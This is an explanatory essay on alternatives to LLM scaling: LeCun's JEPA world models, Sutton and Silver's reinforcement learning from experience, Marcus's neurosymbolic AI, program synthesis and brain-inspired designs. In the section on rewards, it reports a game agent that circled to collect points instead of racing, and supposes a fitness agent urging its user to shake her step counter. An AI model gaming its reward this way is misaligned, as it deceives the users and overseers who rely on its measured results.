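Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton and David Silver think the leading labs are improving the wrong kind of system. Text records what people have already found out, and the three researchers doubt that a machine that learns mainly from text will reach human-level intelligence, whatever the labs add to it. LeCun wants machines to learn how the world works mostly by watching it, and then to plan by predicting the results of their actions, while Sutton and Silver want machines to learn by acting and receiving rewards. Silver was once Sutton's doctoral student and led reinforcement learning at DeepMind until early 2026.

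### LeCun's case against predicting tokens

LeCun accepts that LLMs are good at language and code. But according to Observer, he told a Paris conference in June 2026 that data from cameras and other sensors is messier and harder to predict, and he thinks it needs a different approach.

A ball balanced on the ridge of a roof could fall left or right. An LLM completing a sentence about it can give "left" and "right" a probability of 0.5 each, because it chooses from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 tokens. No program can list every possible next frame of a video this way, because even for a small colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels, the number of possible pictures has more than 470,000 digits. If a program instead predicts a single picture, and training penalises the squared error at each pixel, its best answer is the average of the two futures, which shows a half-transparent ball on each side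 of the roof.

Developers can avoid this blurring by cutting pictures into tokens or by training a generator to produce one plausible future at a time, and modern video generators seldom blur. LeCun objects that these methods waste effort, because a generator has to produce every leaf on a tree even though a robot crossing the garden only needs the position of the trunk.

LeCun has also argued since 2023 that errors accumulate when a model writes one token at a time. If each token has a 0.1 per cent chance of sending the answer irrecoverably off course, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37 per cent chance of staying on course. It is doubtful that such errors are irrecoverable, since models that reason at length often go back to fix mistakes. His own designs also accumulate errors when they predict many steps ahead.

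### Has a child seen more than an LLM has read?

LeCun often compares chatbots with small children. In July he argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). In a 2024 post, he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in about 10^15 bytes through the optic nerves, which have about 2 million fibres carrying 10 bytes per second each. He reckoned this was 50 times the amount of text used to train the biggest LLMs.

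The result depends heavily on the figure of 10 bytes. In later talks LeCun has used about one byte a second per fibre, which gives roughly 10^14 bytes. This rate is closer to the biological evidence. Koch and colleagues measured signals in guinea-pig retinas in 2006 and estimated that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second, or a little over a million bytes. Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens come to about 6 × 10^13 bytes, so the child receives about twice as much data.

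Bytes are also a poor measure of how much there is to learn, because each frame of vision is nearly the same as the last. At the rate of ordinary streamed video, about a gigabyte an hour, the child's 16,000 hours would take up a quarter as many bytes as Llama 3's text. Text can be compressed too, so which is larger depends on how each is compressed. LeCun replies that repetition is useful, because a system can learn to predict only where there are regularities.

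Meta has since trained a model on over a million hours of video, more than 60 times a four-year-old's waking life, and the model is still far less competent than a four-year-old. Children born blind learn to talk and reason without any visual input, though they learn a great deal by touch and movement. The comparison therefore fails as an argument about the amount of data, but it is more persuasive as an argument that children have a better way of learning, or that acting on the world teaches them things that watching does not.

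### How a joint embedding predictive architecture works

LeCun's alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which he proposed in 2022. A JEPA does not predict the next picture. An encoder first turns each picture into a list of numbers, called its representation, and a predictor then estimates the representation of the next picture from the current one and the robot's action. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) gives a compact version of the training loss, which in slightly simplified form is:

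L = ‖P(E(o_k), a_k) − E(o_{k+1})‖² + λR(E)

Here o_k is the camera image at step k, a_k is the action, E is the encoder and P is the predictor. The first term measures how far the prediction is from the representation of what happened. Because the encoder is also trained, it can leave out the leaves, which nobody could predict, and keep the trunk.

But this freedom also allows the encoder to give every picture the same numbers. The predictor is then always right and the first term falls to zero, even though the system has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. An LLM can't collapse in this way, because it can't change the tokens it has to predict.

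The term λR(E) is one remedy. A recent version, SIGReg, which LeCun developed with Randall Balestriero, penalises the encoder unless its representations are spread out like a bell curve in every direction. As Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026), in *LeWAM*, write it:

R = (1/M) Σ T(Zu_m)

Z holds the representations of a batch of pictures, and each u_m is one of M random directions. T measures how far the representations depart from a standard bell curve along that direction. A collapsed encoder produces a single spike, so it gets a large penalty. When Fu's team trained an existing JEPA without SIGReg on a simulated pushing task, they could recover none of the task's state from its representations.

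Other versions require each number in the representation to vary from picture to picture and penalize numbers that duplicate one another. Another common remedy uses two encoders. The training program adjusts the first directly. The second supplies the targets, and its parameters are a slowly changing average of the first's, so the program can't reduce the loss simply by changing the targets.

A trained JEPA can plan without any reward. Someone gives it a picture of the goal, and the software then does the following:

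1. It encodes the current camera picture and the goal picture.
2. It draws several hundred sequences of actions at random.
3. The predictor estimates where each sequence would lead, and the software measures how far that is from the goal's representation.
4. It keeps the best few sequences, draws new ones similar to them, and repeats this several times.
5. The robot carries out the first action of the final plan, takes a new picture, and the process starts again.

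If a representation had only two numbers and the goal were (3, 1), an action predicted to lead to (1, 0) would end 2 + 1 = 3 away from the goal. An action predicted to lead to (2, 1) would end only 1 away, so the software would select that one. Real representations have hundreds of thousands of numbers, but they are compared the same way.

### V-JEPA 2's robot experiments

The best-known test of the design comes from Meta, where LeCun was still chief AI scientist. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained an encoder of about a billion parameters on internet video by hiding patches of each clip and having the predictor fill in their representations. Because those videos contain no record of a robot's actions, the team then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of recordings from Droid, a public dataset of people steering a robot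 arm by remote control. The model received the video and the gripper's position, but no information about the task or whether the person had succeeded.

They then ran the model on arms of the same type in two laboratories that do not appear in Droid, with no further training. For comparison they used Octo, a model that imitates human demonstrations. Its developers had pretrained it on more than a million recorded robot movements, and Assran's team trained it further on all of Droid. Each model made ten attempts at each task in each laboratory:

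| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

This is impressive for so little robot data, though 13 successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 41 to 85 per cent. The researchers also divided the pick-and-place tasks into stages, which is the part of planning that current systems find hardest. They supplied two intermediate pictures, one of the gripper holding the object and one of the object near its destination, and the software switched between them after a fixed number of steps. Each action could move the gripper at most about 13 centimetres, and the researchers tried several camera positions before they found one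 that worked well.

Assran and colleagues also tested LeCun's claim that predicting pixels is wasteful. They ran the same search method with Nvidia's Cosmos, a video generator they had trained further on Droid. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action and never completed a pick-and-place task. V-JEPA 2-AC considered ten times as many candidate actions in 16 seconds and placed the cup in 80 per cent of attempts. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the two models differ in much more than what they predict, and the team believed nobody had reported using Cosmos to control a robot before.

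### Later results, from Meta and from LeCun's company

In October 2026 another Meta team reported training predictors of up to 8 billion parameters on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026, *RoboJEPA*). Using these predictors, a real arm could grasp, lift, and pick and place objects from a single picture of the final state, without the intermediate pictures. Larger models succeeded more often. Only models with at least 2 billion parameters reliably kept the gripper closed after grasping an object; smaller ones often dropped it.

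The model's prediction error also fell along a smooth curve as the team added compute, much as it does for LLMs. In simulation, only models trained with more than 10^22 operations could solve object-handling tasks in which the step that looks best now is the wrong one. That is about a two-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, so these models could be scaled up much further. These results support LeCun's design, but they also fit the view that scale matters more than design.

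The models still often fail to reach distant goals. Fu and colleagues tested LeWM, a small JEPA from earlier in 2026, in simulation. It reached goals 100 steps away in 10.9 per cent of attempts and completed tasks with a lot of contact between objects in 28.6 per cent. Their own model succeeded in 46.2 and 89.7 per cent of attempts, respectively. It had also learned to imitate recorded actions, and it began its search with those imitations instead of random movements. So part of LeWM's problem was that a search starting from random movements rarely finds a good plan, however accurate the predictions are.

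V-JEPA 2-AC and RoboJEPA also have a subtler weakness, which the ball on the roof illustrates. Each makes a single prediction, so when two different futures are possible and the difference matters, it must predict a compromise between them, as the pixel predictor did. A JEPA could predict several futures with probabilities, but *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, notes that researchers have so far verified one such design only in theory and in toy experiments.

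LeCun's group has also worked out conditions under which a JEPA learns the true state of the world and not just a convenient summary. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) describes a proof by David Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero that a JEPA with SIGReg recovers hidden quantities such as position and speed if, among other conditions, the training data covers the possible states evenly. The researchers tested this with a simulated two-jointed arm. When the training data covered the arm's positions evenly, the model recovered the joint angles with an R² of about 0.95, where 1 is perfect. When the data came from a program pursuing a goal, R² never rose above 0.5. This is a problem for anyone hoping that robots will learn from their daily work, since a robot at work mostly repeats the movements its job requires.

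LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has so far shown much less than Meta has. Its head of world models, Michael Rabbat, said in September that it was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report. LeCun hopes the approach will lead "perhaps all the way to human intelligence", but not within the next year. JEPA models have performed short physical tasks with a few objects, after training on modest amounts of robot data, but planning over days, or planning anything other than moving objects, is still a proposal.

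It isn't clear how much this matters for AGI, which concerns cognitive tasks. A system that couldn't load a dishwasher might still qualify. LeCun therefore needs the stronger claim that all good planning, including planning office work, depends on a kind of world model that LLMs will not acquire. He may be right, but experiments with cups and boxes can't show it, and LLMs have become much better at long office tasks.

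The labs no longer train only on text, either. Leading models also learn from images and video, and Google DeepMind builds video world models of its own. Assran's team connected its encoder to an LLM, and the combination beat other models of its size on several tests of video understanding. If a JEPA turns out to be what LLMs lack, a leading lab could add one.

### Learning from reward

Silver and Sutton published their own programme, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, in April 2025. It predicts that agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning mainly from experience, which will eventually far exceed the human data behind today's systems, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*. Such agents would keep learning for months or years, act through sensors and tools as well as text, and could reason in ways that no person does.

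These agents' rewards would also come from measured results rather than people's opinions. If an agent proposes an unusual way to fertilise wheat, an expert who rates the plan before anyone has tried it can reward only what looks right to her, so the agent can't learn to be much better than she is. If the reward depended on the measured yield instead, the agent could learn from a successful plan that she would have rejected.

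The trouble with harvests is that they come late. Sutton's best-known contribution, temporal-difference learning, lets an agent learn before it knows how things turn out. The agent keeps an estimate V(s) of the total future reward it can expect from each situation s, counting later rewards for less. When it acts, it receives a reward r and arrives in a new situation s′. It then calculates the temporal-difference error:

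δ = r + gV(s′) − V(s)

The discount g, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. Suppose the agent expected a total of 2, so V(s) = 2. It receives a reward of 1 and estimates that the new situation is worth 3. If g is 0.9, the error is 1 + 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 1.7, so things are going better than the agent expected. It raises its old estimate by a fraction of the error, called the learning rate. If the learning rate is 0.1, V(s) goes from 2 to 2.17.

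The next time the agent moves into s from some earlier situation, the higher V(s) raises the estimate for that situation too. Over many attempts, the effect of a reward spreads back to the decisions that led to it. Transformer notes that neuroscientists later found that the brain's dopamine system seems to use much the same rule. The simple form of reinforcement learning common for LLMs is cruder, because it gives every token in an attempt the same score based on the final result.

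### What AlphaZero showed

The best evidence for learning without human examples is AlphaZero, which Silver's team at DeepMind presented in 2017. It learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone. For each position, its neural network gave every move a probability and estimated who would win. The program used both to search ahead, and usually found a better move than the network's first guess. It played against itself in this way, and training adjusted the network to match the moves the search had chosen and the results of the games.

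AlphaZero began by playing random chess moves. After about four hours of training, using thousands of specialised chips, it overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. In a 1,000-game match, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

An experiment with its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, tested more directly whether human examples hold a system back. DeepMind trained one network on the games of expert Go players and another purely by self-play. The network trained on human games was far stronger at first and remained better at predicting experts' moves, but the self-taught one overtook it within a day. For Go, this result supports Silver's comparison of human data to a fossil fuel that provided a shortcut, and self-learning to a renewable one. Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária* quotes the comparison from his remarks to Wired.

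But board games suit this method unusually well. The rules determine exactly what each move will do, so a program can play without a board or an opponent. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours of training. Two people playing hour-long games without a break would need about 5,000 years to play that many. The result is also beyond dispute, since every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw. A company that wants an agent to run its business has no perfect simulator and may wait years for a result, and the people running it may disagree about what counts as success.

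DeepMind relaxed one of these conditions with MuZero, which it presented in 2019. MuZero learned to predict the consequences of its moves instead of looking them up in the rules, and it matched AlphaZero at all three games. This was progress towards handling situations in which nobody knows the rules, but MuZero still practised on millions of games that software ran quickly and scored perfectly.

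### Oak Lab and Ineffable Intelligence

Sutton's "big world hypothesis" would explain why AlphaZero's success might not carry over. In the Sequoia Capital podcast, he and his co-founder Khurram Javed say the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's knowledge will always be approximate and must keep being updated. They call synthetic data "a big mistake". If they are right, an agent can't do all its learning in a simulator and then stop, as AlphaZero did.

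Their company, Oak Lab, is named after Sutton's proposed architecture, OaK, short for "options and knowledge". 钟 (2026), in *年近70，强化学习之父Sutton创业成立Oak Lab，向LLM范式宣战*, describes OaK as a way of planning over long periods with a world model. An option is a course of action that lasts until some stopping point, such as walking to the door. Sutton has said in talks that the agent would pick out features of its experience that might be worth bringing about, such as being near a charging point, and learn an option for reaching each one. It would then learn to predict where each option leads and how much reward it brings, so that it could plan in a few large steps instead of thousands of tiny movements. The agent would replace features that didn't help with planning.

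Researchers have studied options since the 1990s, but nobody has shown the whole cycle working at scale. The cycle also depends on solving continual learning. Oak Lab's long-term target is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. At one byte each, a trillion parameters would need the memory of 13 H100 chips, which together draw about 9 kilowatts, roughly 450 times the target. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab* quotes Sutton as saying that deep learning needs "fundamentally new ideas", so he isn't claiming to have a finished method.

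The approach of Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is closer to the methods that have worked in games. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that the company hired several more DeepMind veterans in September. One of them, Junhyuk Oh, had led a project in which a program discovered a reinforcement-learning rule that outperformed hand-designed ones on Atari games. Silver wants a system that discovers "the foundations of all knowledge" for itself. The company had no established product when it raised its first funding in April, and it has not yet shown publicly that the method works outside games and other tasks with clear scores.

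### Where pure experience would start, and what would reward it

Pretraining helps LLMs succeed often enough to learn from rewards, which an agent that starts without human data may be unable to do. Suppose an agent has to find a particular 20-character command on a keyboard with 50 keys. Typing at random, it would succeed about once in 10^34 attempts, and until then it would get no reward to learn from. A model pretrained on the manual might succeed once in 100 attempts, which is often enough for reinforcement learning to improve it further.

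DeepMind met this problem in the video game StarCraft, where random play hardly ever leads to a sensible strategy. Its 2019 program AlphaStar, to which Silver contributed, therefore began by imitating human games. AlphaProof, another of Silver's projects, reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad by combining a pretrained language model with reinforcement learning and an automatic proof checker. Sutton can reply that animals learn without reading anything, but evolution gives them a head start that an untrained network lacks.

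The labs have also adopted much of what Sutton and Silver recommend, since they now follow pretraining with reinforcement learning. Sutton argued in June that generative AI is good at imitation but can't evaluate its own output, and so can't make real discoveries. AlphaEvolve, which found a new method for multiplying matrices, is a counterexample if one counts the whole system, including the automatic test that evaluated the LLM's output. Sutton could fairly answer that people wrote the test and that the LLM stopped learning when its training ended. He and the labs therefore now disagree mainly about whether reinforcement learning should come first and whether it should ever stop.

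Neither side has a good source of rewards for open-ended work. Silver and Sutton suggest combining measurements to suit each goal. For a user who wants to get fitter, the agent might use her heart rate, sleep and daily steps, and her feedback would correct the mixture. This is sensible, but the agent would learn to improve the measurements, which may not improve her fitness. OpenAI researchers once trained an agent on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent stopped racing and drove in circles, collecting points. Similarly, a fitness agent could raise the step count by telling its user to shake her step counter.

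User feedback would probably catch the problem with the step counter, because the user would notice it. Feedback would be much less reliable for a hospital or a power grid, where the harm might appear years later and nobody could let the agent fail 44 million times first. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist, argues in Transformer that LLMs are easier to steer in this respect, because they absorb roughly normal human values along with the text. An agent that learned only from reward would need someone to specify those values, or would have to learn them from people.

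## The view that AI needs symbols, programs or brain-like structure

LeCun, Sutton and Silver disagree with the leading labs about what a neural network should learn from, but they still expect AI to rely mainly on one. Other researchers think the usual kind of network has the wrong structure for general intelligence, whatever data it learns from. Some want to combine it with explicit rules, some want machines that learn by writing programs, and some want to copy the organisation of the human mind or brain.

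### Why Marcus wants variables and rules

Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks learn well but generalise badly, and that symbolic systems do the reverse. His 2025 essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* calls this the essential premise of combining the two. *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) gives the example of a simple network trained to return binary numbers unchanged. The training numbers are 0010, 1000, 1010 and 0100, all of them even. A person who sees the rule can also return 1111, but the network typically returns 1110. This is because each digit has its own output unit with its own weights, and training only ever pushed the last unit towards 0.

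A program avoids this with a variable, a placeholder that can stand for anything of a certain kind. The rule f(x) = x works for every number, including those nobody has tried. Rules can also be combined, so a program with one rule for "mother of x" and another for "employer of x" can work out who "the employer of Ann's mother" is, even if it has never processed that phrase. Linguists use the term compositionality when the meaning of a whole follows from its parts and their arrangement. In 1999 Marcus and his colleagues found that seven-month-old babies who had heard patterns such as "la ta ta" recognised the same pattern in new syllables. Marcus takes this as evidence that people use something like variables from very early in life.

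The binary example doesn't carry over directly to LLMs. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, and attention can copy a token from one place to another, so current models return 1111 correctly. Marcus also quoted a GPT-2 output that placed clothes left at the dry cleaner's "at my mom's house", a mistake models no longer make.

Marcus doesn't want to go back to rules alone either, because rules don't explain how a machine learns. Cyc, the hand-built store of common sense, now holds more than 25 million statements, according to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, but a rule such as "people love their children" has exceptions, and somebody has to write those down too. The article also describes a hybrid by Jiayuan Mao, then at MIT, in which a network recognises the objects in a picture and a symbolic program answers questions about how they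 are arranged. Mao says a network alone would need 700,000 examples to reach 99 per cent accuracy, while her hybrid needs a tenth as many, and reaches 92 per cent with a hundredth as many.

### A network that proposes and a program that checks

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry shows how such a division of labour can work on hard problems. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the school theorem that a triangle ABC with equal sides AB and AC has equal angles at B and C.

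1. A symbolic engine applies fixed rules of geometry to the known facts until it can deduce nothing more. It doesn't reach the goal.
2. A language model suggests a new point, D, the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine tries again. BD equals DC, AB equals AC, and the triangles ABD and ACD share the side AD. The two triangles are therefore congruent, so the angles at B and C are equal.

On harder problems the loop repeats. Infinitely many points could be added, so the engine can't try them all and needs the model's guesses. A bad guess just wastes time, because the engine accepts only what follows from its rules.

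The team trained the model without human proofs. They had the engine deduce what it could from random geometric figures, which produced 100 million theorems with proofs. Some proofs relied on a point that the theorem didn't mention, and the model learned from these which points are worth adding.

On 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaGeometry's engine solved 14 alone, 15 with suggestions from GPT-4, 18 with hand-written tips, and 25 with its own trained model. GPT-4 alone solved none. *Newclid* (2024), a rewrite of the software, treats the engine as the more important half and reports that AlphaGeometry "overfits" on Olympiad problems compared with plane geometry in general.

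AlphaProof applies the same idea to other branches of mathematics. Its network reads the current state of a proof in Lean, a language in which software can verify every step. The network suggests next steps and estimates how many remain, and a search program tries the most promising suggestions. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, report that AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry at the 2024 Olympiad, including one that only five contestants solved. Each solution took two to three days of computing. AlphaProof did not solve the other two problems, both in combinatorics.

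The main weakness of these systems is that problems must first be translated into a formal language. Experts had to rewrite the 2024 problems in Lean by hand. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, report that the improved program solved 84 per cent of the Olympiad's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. Its formal language could not express another 12 per cent, so it solved nearly all the problems it could express. Google's Gemini translated 33 of the 44 problems that the language could express. A checker can't catch a mistranslation, because a valid proof of the wrong theorem is still valid. Questions outside mathematics and software, such as what makes a contract fair, often can't be translated into a formal language at all.

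Hybrids also lost their lead at the Olympiad within a year. In July 2025, experimental LLMs from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard. They wrote their proofs in ordinary prose, within the contestants' time limit and without a formal checker. Mathematics at this level therefore doesn't require a checker, though checkers are still valuable for proofs too long or unfamiliar for people to verify.

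### Whether planning needs a symbolic planner

Planning is a fairer test of Marcus's view, because he has long cited it as something LLMs do badly. One of his favourite examples is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus describes an experiment by Duggan and colleagues at Tufts University with a robotic version of the puzzle. A hybrid of a neural network and a symbolic planner completed the three-block puzzle in 95 per cent of attempts, against 34 per cent for the best purely neural model. The hybrid also succeeded in 78 per cent of attempts with four blocks, which it had not seen in training, while the neural models failed every time. Marcus concedes that the hybrid was built for this one purpose.

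Other robot studies had similar results. *SYMBOLIZER* (2026) found that symbolic search beat direct planning by vision-language models (LLMs that also take in images) by a wide margin. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), small open models identified the contents of a simulated scene, and a symbolic planner tracked which actions were possible. Together they substantially outperformed larger models that chose each action directly from what they saw.

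LLMs do much better when they get a formal description of the problem and don't have to perceive anything. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new planning problems and gave the models no tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, and the best of three specialised symbolic planners solved 234. When the researchers replaced every meaningful name with a random string, Gemini still solved 231. With the original names, GPT-5 solved 205 and the older GPT-3.5 solved none. The planners still did clearly better in some areas, such as routing a team of rovers, and they typically needed only seconds on a single processor core, while the LLMs needed large clusters of chips.

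*Planning with Transformers* (2026) gives some support to both sides. The researchers trained a language model to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with up to 15 disks, which takes at least 32,767 moves, and it succeeded 92 per cent of the time. Most of its errors came from arithmetic with numbers it had not seen in training, which is the weakness Marcus described. When the researchers handled the arithmetic separately, the failures disappeared. Networks can evidently learn to plan, but a symbolic planner often needs far less computation and is more dependable once someone has described the problem to it.

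### Is an LLM that runs code already neurosymbolic?

After a leak of the source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Marcus pointed in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* to a 3,167-line file at its centre, full of if-then rules of the kind AI researchers wrote in the 1960s. He concluded that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. He also counts any LLM that runs code as a hybrid. In a May post, Marcus (2026) called the labs' use of such tools "absolute vindication".

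Marcus has a point about running code. If a model writes a short program to add up a million numbers, the computer binds variables and applies operations as he recommends, and it gets a sum that the network alone would probably get wrong. He was already using this broad definition in 2020, when he listed Google Search and AlphaGo as hybrids, so he didn't invent it to claim the labs' success.

The if-then rules are weaker evidence. All software contains them, and in a harness they mostly pass messages, check permissions and run commands, while the model determines what gets written. Showing that the rules made the difference would require running an old model in the new harness and a new model in the old one, and Marcus cites no such test. The planning results are evidence against Marcus's claim, since scores rose from zero for GPT-3.5 to 205 for GPT-5 without any tools.

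The labs' coding agents now bear out Marcus's modest claim that capable AI will use symbolic tools. They don't support his much stronger 2020 claim that systems which don't reason over detailed, structured models of the world "will forever resemble GPT-2", because they improved enormously while the network at their core remained a transformer with no explicit symbols built in. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) calls neurosymbolic AI a "broad church". If it is broad enough to include every LLM with a code interpreter, neurosymbolic AI is part of the current approach and no longer an alternative to it.

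### Program synthesis

François Chollet wants machines to learn programs as well as use them as tools. He left Google and founded Ndea with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, according to The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI*. The company's method, program synthesis, searches for a program that turns every example input into the matching output. A few lines of code can capture a rule from two or three examples and apply it exactly.

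Here is a toy puzzle in the style of Chollet's ARC-AGI tests. Each group of three digits is a row of a grid, 0 is an empty cell, and the other digits are colours.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First example | 100 / 100 / 000 | 000 / 002 / 002 |
| Second example | 010 / 100 / 000 | 000 / 000 / 022 |
| New grid | 101 / 100 / 000 | ? |

Suppose the machine has ten operations, including "mirror left to right", "turn upside down" (a half turn), "drop coloured cells to the bottom" and "change colour 1 to 2". It tries short programs first. "Half turn, change colour" fits the first example but wrongly turns the second input into 000 / 002 / 020. It then finds a three-step program, "mirror, drop, change colour", that fits both examples. On the new grid, this program gives 000 / 002 / 202.

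This language has only 1,110 programs of up to three steps, so a computer can try them all in an instant. But a language with b operations has bⁿ programs of n steps. A more realistic language might have 100 operations, which gives 10²⁰ programs of ten steps. At a million programs a second, trying them all would take about three million years.

The network takes the examples as input and gives each possible operation a probability, and the search starts with the likeliest programs. If the network gives the correct operation a probability of one half at each of ten steps, the whole program has a probability of 1 in 1,024. Probabilities can't add up to more than one, so at most 1,024 programs can be that likely, and the search will find the correct one within 1,024 tries. If the network gives the correct operation a probability of only 5 per cent at each step, the search may need 10 trillion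 tries, which would take about four months. Ndea describes this kind of guidance as its way past the computing bottleneck.

Programs can also contain neural networks. *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Chaudhuri, 2025) surveys systems in which symbolic search chooses a program's structure and ordinary network training sets the numbers inside it. One step of such a program might use a network to find the dog in a photograph.

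The guiding network has to recognise what an unfamiliar puzzle requires, but researchers turned to programs because networks generalise poorly. The choice of operations matters just as much. The program for the toy puzzle would be much longer if "drop" were not already one of the operations, and nobody knows what the basic operations would be for a task such as calming an angry customer.

Machines can partly solve this by adding their own operations. *DreamCoder* (Ellis and colleagues, 2021) saves useful pieces of code and builds later programs from them. If a ten-step program consists of two saved pieces of five steps each, the search covers only about 10,000 combinations instead of 10²⁰. DreamCoder started with basic arithmetic and list operations and found formulas for over 90 per cent of a set of 60 physical laws. That is among the best results in the field, but people chose the laws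 and supplied clean data for each.

Ndea has no public result to compare with AlphaProof. Its founders liken program synthesis in 2025 to deep learning around 2012. They say that every leading lab is exploring program synthesis, but that most consider it a small part of what AGI needs. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is one example of this work. At its founding, Ndea called program synthesis and deep learning "equally important", but by April 2026 it was describing its project, "Symbolic Descent", as an alternative to deep learning.

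### Designs based on the mind and brain

Zhu Songchun, who founded the Beijing institute BIGAI, sums up his programme as "small data, big task". He thinks LLM developers use enormous amounts of data to train models on narrow tasks, while animals learn many tasks from little data. As an example, he often cites crows in Japan that drop nuts on the road for cars to crack, then wait for the lights to change before collecting them.

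In *Dark, Beyond Deep* (2020), Zhu and his colleagues name five things that aren't directly visible in an image but help explain it: what objects are for, how they behave physically, what people intend, what causes what, and what people value. They want machines to reason about these explicitly. In a 2015 experiment, his group's program was shown one person choosing a tool to crack a nut. It inferred which physical quantities mattered, such as the force on the nut, and used them to pick the best substitute from a set of other objects. A system trained only to recognise hammers would have no basis for choosing a substitute such as a stone.

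BIGAI's best-known system is Tong Tong, a virtual girl that it presented in January 2024 and compared with a child of three or four. In demonstrations, Tong Tong straightens a crooked picture and fetches a towel for spilled milk without being told to, because the software gives the character its own goals and values. Tong Tong shows more initiative than most chatbots, but the institute designed both the character and the simulated home, and the hard part is getting the same behavior in the real world.

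Zeng Yi, at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, copies the brain at a lower level, using spiking networks. Units in an ordinary network pass on numbers, but a unit in a spiking network builds up charge, loses some over time, and sends out a pulse only when the charge reaches a threshold. Suppose a unit keeps 80 per cent of its charge each millisecond, gains 0.3 from each incoming pulse, and fires when its charge reaches 1. If pulses arrive every millisecond, it fires on the fifth. If they arrive every two milliseconds, its charge never rises above 0.83 and it never fires. The timing of pulses therefore carries information. A suitable chip also uses very little energy while a unit is silent.

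Training such networks is difficult because a small change to a weight usually makes no difference to whether a unit fires, so the training program can't calculate which direction of change is better. Researchers get round this by treating the threshold as a smooth slope during training, or by using local rules that strengthen a connection when one unit fires just before another. Networks in Zeng's platform, BrainCog, classify images, play simple games and control robots. In an earlier experiment, his group placed three identical robots in front of a mirror, and each identified its own reflection by comparing the movements it detected with predictions of its own movements. These are interesting pieces of cognition, but far from a general system.

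The largest spiking model, SpikingBrain, is closer to an LLM. Another team at Zeng's institute adapted it from an existing LLM in 2025, and it performed about as well as comparable open models. It started answering more than 100 times faster when given four million tokens of text, but this speedup came mainly from a form of attention that needs less computation, not from the spikes.

CSET collected 850 Chinese papers from 2018 to 2022 on brain-inspired and other techniques that might lead to AGI, and concluded that China's interest is genuine. The number of papers doesn't show how well the techniques work.

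OpenCog Hyperon, led by the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel, combines logical reasoning, neural networks and programs that evolve by trial and error. All of them read from and write to a shared store of facts, goals and code, so they can help one another. If there are a million possible logical deductions, a neural network can help select which to try. Goertzel calls this "cognitive synergy". Each part must produce results in a form that the others can use, which has long been difficult in integrated systems. Earlier versions of OpenCog controlled virtual pets and contributed to a humanoid robot's conversations. Work on Hyperon has mostly gone into the software platform, and the system has not shown abilities close to those of leading LLMs.

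Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, thinks that what makes the brain intelligent is much simpler than its anatomy. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), he estimates that about 96 per cent of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, learns from scratch during a person's life. The rest supplies innate drives such as hunger and curiosity. The cortex has a similar structure nearly everywhere, which suggests that it runs much the same algorithm for sight, language and planning. When researchers rerouted the signals from newborn ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound, that part developed the ability to process images. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes for the entire body, far too little to specify the brain's some 100 trillion connections, so it must mostly specify how to learn them.

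Byrnes argues that LLMs get most of their ability from copying human thought, whereas humanity developed science and technology with nobody to copy. He concludes that an algorithm that can do this exists, and he expects researchers to find it eventually. In *Foom & Doom* (2025) he adds that the algorithm may need far less compute than LLMs do, so a small group could build AGI with little warning. This is a coherent argument that another route exists, but it gives little idea of how long it will take to find. Cortex that looks similar may also differ in important ways. Byrnes has no system to demonstrate, and he works on making such an AI safe rather than on building it.

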